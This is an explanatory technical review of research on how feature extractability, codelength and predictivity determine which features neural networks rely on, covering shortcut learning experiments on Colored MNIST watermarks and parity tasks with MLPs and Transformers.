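*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used linear probes on frozen networks throughout to measure how accurately each feature could be read. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. Probes could read all three features well above chance even from untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 image networks. Color was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

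The researchers then trained networks on images where two features predicted the label equally well. Afterward, color was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, in both architectures. The order before training therefore predicted which feature training would favor. The test covered only two pairs of features, so a random guess would get both right a quarter of the time. The researchers also measured the outcome by a probe's accuracy, which shows which feature the networks represented more strongly but doesn't directly show which one determined their answers.

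Training can also make a useful feature harder for a probe to decode. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, probes decoded shape less accurately from two of AlexNet's layers than before training. Another experiment used strings of bits with an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract and a hard one that required comparing bits. Networks sometimes suppressed the hard feature in favor of the easy one, even though the hard one predicted the label better.

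A probe can find a feature in a trained network that the network has no reason to use. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one of three features while the other two varied independently of the label. Training partly suppressed the irrelevant features, but probes could still decode them with above-chance accuracy. Probing before and after training also gives different results, so a study has to state when it measured extractability.

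### Availability and predictivity

In the fine-tuning experiments, codelength measures how easy a feature is to learn, and the share of spurious-only examples controls how well the spurious feature predicts the label. At a 10% share, the spurious rule gives the right label for 90% of the training data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate these two factors, which they call availability and predictivity, more fully in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They set both directly in the data instead of estimating availability with a probe.

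Each of their artificial examples has two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matches the class 90% of the time, and the shortcut is no more reliable. The researchers turn each number into a pattern of 100 values and add the two patterns to make the input. Multiplying the shortcut's pattern by 64 makes the shortcut more available but adds no information about the class.

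The shortcut and core features are correlated, so even the optimal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore score how closely a network's decisions follow each feature and subtract the core score from the shortcut score. They do the same for the optimal classifier. The network's shortcut bias is its result minus the optimal classifier's, so it is zero when both rely equally on the shortcut relative to the core feature.

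When both features were equally predictive, the networks favored the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied too heavily on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example when it was 64 times as strong and matched the class 85% of the time. The bias was larger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear ones, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it.

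The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square whose colors encoded the two features. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, favored the larger object even when that object's color predicted the class less reliably than the smaller object's.

The result for linear networks suggests that how quickly a network learns a feature doesn't always match how much it relies on that feature. Gradient descent usually learns an amplified feature in fewer steps, even in a linear network. If that holds here, a learning-speed test would favor the shortcut in both linear and nonlinear networks, although only the nonlinear ones end up relying on it much more than they should. Computing a codelength for each feature on these data would show whether codelength also favors the shortcut in both.

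### Changing which feature a model uses without training

Lovering and colleagues caution that their correlations don't show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest first training a model on a related task to make the target feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs less evidence to use that feature during fine-tuning. Without this test, some other property could explain both why a feature has a short codelength and why the model uses it.

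Language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending extractability to this case is not straightforward. In its experiments, telling a version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning which feature to use was ineffective, but explanations or disambiguating examples could work better. All of these methods could be effective for a version trained to follow instructions.

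A single codelength per feature can't predict changes caused by adding an instruction to the prompt, because the weights are the same with and without it. A researcher could compute a prequential codelength in the prompt by adding labeled examples one at a time and summing the log loss on each next label. Comparing the results with and without the instruction would show how many nats it reduces each rule's codelength by, and whether the reduction comes from the first example that distinguishes the rules or from faster learning afterward.

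## Predicting when a network drops a shortcut

A codelength measured on one feature shows how much data a network needs to learn that feature, but not how often the feature gives the wrong label in the data the network will train on. In a March 2026 preprint, Marty and colleagues combine the codelength with this error rate to predict how large a training set must be before a network switches from an easy feature to a more accurate one.

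### Model cost and data cost

The prediction uses a two-part description length, the sum of a model cost and a data cost. For a rule r and N training examples,

$$J_r(N) = M_r + N\,\ell_r$$

Here $M_r$ is the model cost, and $\ell_r$ is the log loss per example that remains after the learner learns the rule. The data cost is $N\ell_r$.

A prequential code has no separate term for the model, so Marty and colleagues use the area between the loss-data curve and its final level in its place. This is essentially the quantity Yang and colleagues call prequential regret.

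Describing a rule takes a fixed number of nats, but the total needed to encode the data grows with every example. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 nats to describe and leaves a loss of 0.50 nats per example, while a more accurate rule takes 200 nats to describe and leaves a loss of 0.05 nats per example. With two possible labels, a learner can also ignore both rules and guess, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats per example.

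| N | Guessing, nats | Shortcut, nats | Accurate rule, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 45 | 203 |
| 200 | 139 | 120 | 210 |
| 400 | 277 | 220 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 520 | 250 |

The lines for the two rules cross at (200 − 20) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 400 examples. Below about 104 examples, neither rule shortens the code for the labels by enough to offset the length of its own description. Marty and colleagues argue that memorizing the labels is the rational solution for a learner with so little data.

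If two rules fit the training data equally well, their lines are parallel, and the rule with the shorter model codelength has the shorter total codelength at every N. In the four ambiguous tasks, both rules fit equally well, so the size of the training set could matter only by changing how easily the learner picked up each rule.

### Partly learned features

A network can also learn a feature partly, for example by picking up the coarse shapes of digits but not the details of handwriting. Marty and colleagues allow for this by cutting off the loss-data curve at earlier points and treating each cutoff as a separate model. If L(i) is the loss after i examples, a model cut off at t examples has the total

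$$J_t(N) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\big[L(i) - L(t)\big] + N L(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} L(i) + (N-t)\,L(t)$$

The prediction at each N uses the lowest total over all cutoffs and features. If the loss never rises with more data, moving the cutoff closer to N never raises the total. The lowest total for a feature is therefore the sum of L(i) up to N, which is its ordinary prequential codelength. This assumes that the loss is the same on the data used to measure the feature and on the original data. In effect, the predicted switch occurs where the two features' codelengths cross.

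Suppose A and B in the earlier example of crossing loss curves were two features that predict the same labels. A network that followed the codelengths would keep using A for several examples after it could have predicted better with B.

### Digits, colors and watermarks

To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues altered Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network must decide whether the digit is at least 5. The images come from two environments. In one, green goes with digits below 5 and red with the rest, and in the other the colors are swapped.

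Some images also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own set of K random patterns, so the watermark identifies the environment and therefore the color code. A network can use the watermark only by memorizing which patterns belong to which environment.

Each of the two main setups compares a simpler rule with a more accurate one. The accuracies and losses below are the best each rule can achieve.

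| | Color or digit | Digit or watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the swapped color code | 25% | 50% |
| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
| Watermark patterns per environment | None | 50 |
| Simpler rule | Color, 75% accurate | Digit, 85% accurate |
| Its remaining loss, nats | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| More accurate rule | Digit, 100% accurate | Color with watermark, 100% accurate |

In the watermark setup, color alone does not help predict the label, because each color is equally common with both labels. The watermark alone does not help either. Together they determine the label exactly, even when it was flipped, because the color depends on the label after any flip.

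To estimate the model cost of a feature, the researchers shuffled everything else among the images, so that only that feature still predicted the label. They then trained new networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on larger and larger samples, with ten runs at each size up to 500 examples and three at each larger size. They computed the data cost from the same networks' loss on test images from the original distribution.

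The researchers trained another series of networks on the original, unshuffled data to see which feature each one used. One behavioral measure was accuracy on test sets where only one feature predicts the label. The other was the accuracy gap, the drop in accuracy after shuffling one feature among the test images. A large gap means the network's answers depended on that feature. They placed the observed switch at the training-set size where one feature's gap overtakes the other's.

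Comparing gaps favors the more accurate feature. Shuffling the colors lowers a color-only network's accuracy from 75% to 50%, while shuffling the digits lowers a digit-only network's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Suppose a network follows the digit on a third of the images and the color on the other two thirds. Both gaps are then about 17 points, so the network counts as switching even though it still follows color on most images. This would place the observed switch at a somewhat smaller N than the test sets for single features would.

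### Predicted and observed switches

In both setups, the networks switched from the simpler rule to the more accurate one. Marty and colleagues report that the switches coincided with the predicted training-set sizes. They then varied the share of flipped labels, the balance between environments and the number of watermark patterns. Across all configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed training-set sizes at the switch was 0.976.

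Making the simpler feature less accurate moved the switch to smaller training sets, because each example then took more bits to encode using that feature. According to the paper's text, a larger bank of watermark patterns delays the switch, but according to a figure caption, it makes the switch earlier.

The text must be right, because a larger bank increases the codelength needed to specify the watermark rule but doesn't change the rule's slope. Even a learner that already understood the color codes would have to guess the label the first time it saw each pattern. These guesses add up to about 69 nats with 50 patterns per environment and 139 with 100, so the crossing point moves to a larger N. The same caption describes the predicted and observed sizes as nearly equal, so the observed switches also came at larger N.

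The watermark setup also shows how more data can make a network less robust. The networks relied most on the digit at intermediate training set sizes, then switched to the watermark with more data. The watermark rule would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks, where the digit would still be useful. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the training data can act as regularization.

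The correlation of 0.976 combines different setups. If the watermark switches generally need much more data than the color switches, that difference alone could produce a high correlation. The closeness of the predicted and observed sizes is better evidence, and it isn't circular, because the predictions come from networks that learned each feature separately. It would help to know whether the codelength predicts the switch better than the point where the two held-out losses cross, because both would move in the same direction when the researchers change the noise or the number of patterns.

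The calculation predicts abrupt switches because it selects one feature at each N, but the observed switches were gradual. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks near the switch combine part of the complex feature with what is still useful in the simpler one. Averaging over runs that switch abruptly at slightly different values of N could also make the change look gradual.

The researchers acknowledge that their candidate rules use entirely separate features, some of them perfectly predictive, whereas real features overlap and interact. They tested only one kind of network on one family of small image tasks because, they say, measuring codelength requires so much computation.

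### Why ease alone doesn't predict use

The shortcut in the invented example is always easier to learn, but it has the lower total only below 400 examples. To predict which rule a network will use, a researcher needs to know how well each rule fits and how large the training set is, as well as how easy each rule is to learn.

This may help explain the fine-tuning results of Lovering and colleagues, who compared codelength ratios with the share of spurious-only sentences that a model needed. Suppose half of their 2,000 original sentences contained the spurious feature. Then two spurious-only sentences (a share of about 0.1%) would add about 14 nats to the data's codelength under the spurious rule, twenty would add about 98, and a hundred would add about 335.

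With nearest-noun agreement as the spurious feature, GPT-2's codelength was 115 bits (80 nats) longer for the target feature. By this rough calculation, GPT-2 would switch to the target feature when counterexamples to the shortcut made up between 0.1% and 1% of the sentences. We can't calculate this share from the ratio of the two codelengths. The ratio also leaves out the total number of sentences, although doubling the data at the same share would double the codelength that counterexamples add.

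### Features made from parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) compares fully connected networks (MLPs) with small Transformers on data whose features have known difficulty and accuracy. Each feature is a string of d bits, and its value is the parity of a hidden subset of half of them. Longer strings are harder to learn. To lower a feature's accuracy, Paren makes its parity disagree with the label in some examples. String length and accuracy correspond to availability and predictivity, respectively.

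Paren measured accuracy rather than codelength, so its results test the cost account only indirectly. The comparison between architectures is also loosely controlled. At the same width setting, the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. They had a different learning rate and, unlike the MLPs, used dropout and weight decay.

One experiment gave the networks two features. The first had 8 bits and was 85% accurate. The second had between 6 and 12 bits, and its accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case.

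This fits the codelength explanation. Replacing an 85% accurate feature with a 90% accurate one saves about 0.098 nats per example, or 780 nats over 8,000 examples and 7,800 over 80,000. The larger saving can offset a much longer description of the model. The MLPs trained for 10,000 steps at every dataset size, so extra steps can't explain their result.

### Five features of increasing difficulty

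A harder test used five features, with the longer ones more accurate. The features were arranged so that whenever one was wrong, all the less accurate ones were wrong too, which prevented a network from gaining accuracy by taking a vote among them.

| Bits | Possible hidden subsets | Accuracy | Remaining loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 20 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 8 | 70 | 80% | 0.50 |
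| 10 | 252 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 12 | 924 | 100% | 0.00 |

According to the codelength account, a network should move down this table as N grows, though it may skip some rows. No network came close to 100% accuracy on new data. With 8,000 examples, a narrow Transformer reached almost 78%, far above the best MLP, but the MLPs did better on larger training sets. The 8-bit feature allows an accuracy close to 78%, but other combinations of features could give the same score. Shuffling each feature in turn, as Marty and colleagues did, would show which features the networks used.

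The result is surprising because Transformers learned the 12-bit feature easily on its own, reaching 100% accuracy on new data after training on 2,400 examples. If they did no worse than guessing up to that point, the codelength was at most about 1,660 nats. Relying on the 8-bit feature for 8,000 examples gives a data codelength of about 4,000 nats, so the 12-bit feature should already have given a shorter codelength at that size.

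The likely explanation is that a feature is easier to learn alone. A network that receives only the 12-bit feature has to find the right six bits among 924 possible choices. With all five features present, the input has 40 bits and there are about 3.8 million choices. The model's codelength therefore depends on what else is in the input. The shuffling method accounts for this because the other features stay in the image, even though they no longer predict the label.

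### When more data leaves too few steps

Transformers trained for a fixed number of steps sometimes did worse with more data. The table shows their accuracy on a single 18-bit feature without noise. Networks trained for up to 10,000 steps in the fixed schedule and up to 1.25N steps in the scaled schedule, where N is the number of training examples. The scaled limit is about 320 passes through the data at any dataset size.

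| Training examples | Fixed, training data | Fixed, new data | Scaled, training data | Scaled, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and the fixed schedule, the Transformers fit the training data but didn't learn the parity. With 80,000 examples, they couldn't even fit the training data in 10,000 steps. The scaled schedule solved this problem at 80,000 examples, but the slowdown reappeared with 22-bit features. Accuracy on the training data was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. (At 8,000 examples the two schedules are identical, so the difference of about five points on new data in that row gives an idea of how much results vary between sets of runs.)

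Splitting the codelength into a part for the model and a part for the data assumes that loss falls toward a final level as N grows. Under the fixed schedule, the Transformers' accuracy on new data rose and then fell back to chance, so their loss probably didn't follow this pattern. If the final loss is higher than some of the earlier losses, those earlier losses add negative amounts to the part attributed to the model.

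Another experiment combined five weak features, each 60% accurate, with one perfectly accurate feature. Networks trained for up to 100,000 steps, either on a fixed set of 8,000 examples or on new examples in every batch. New examples improved the MLPs' accuracy, but the Transformers often did worse with them than with the fixed set. Networks given new examples saw up to 25.6 million of them. Even the best combination of the weak features leaves a loss of about 0.60 nats per example, so encoding the labels of 25.6 million examples without the accurate feature would take about 15 million nats.

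The Transformers should have switched to the accurate feature long before then if only N mattered. A codelength measured with the same schedule might have predicted their failure. Transformers trained on new examples of a single 12-bit feature for 10,000 steps stayed at chance, so the codelength under that schedule would keep growing at the guessing rate or faster.

The order in which a network sees the data can also affect its accuracy. Paren also trained Transformers for 10,000 steps with 80,000 examples available, but gave some of them only a tenth of the examples at first. The best schedule used this smaller set for the first 90% of training and all the data for the rest. Every schedule had the same feature, full data set and number of steps, so the difference in accuracy came from when the network received the examples.
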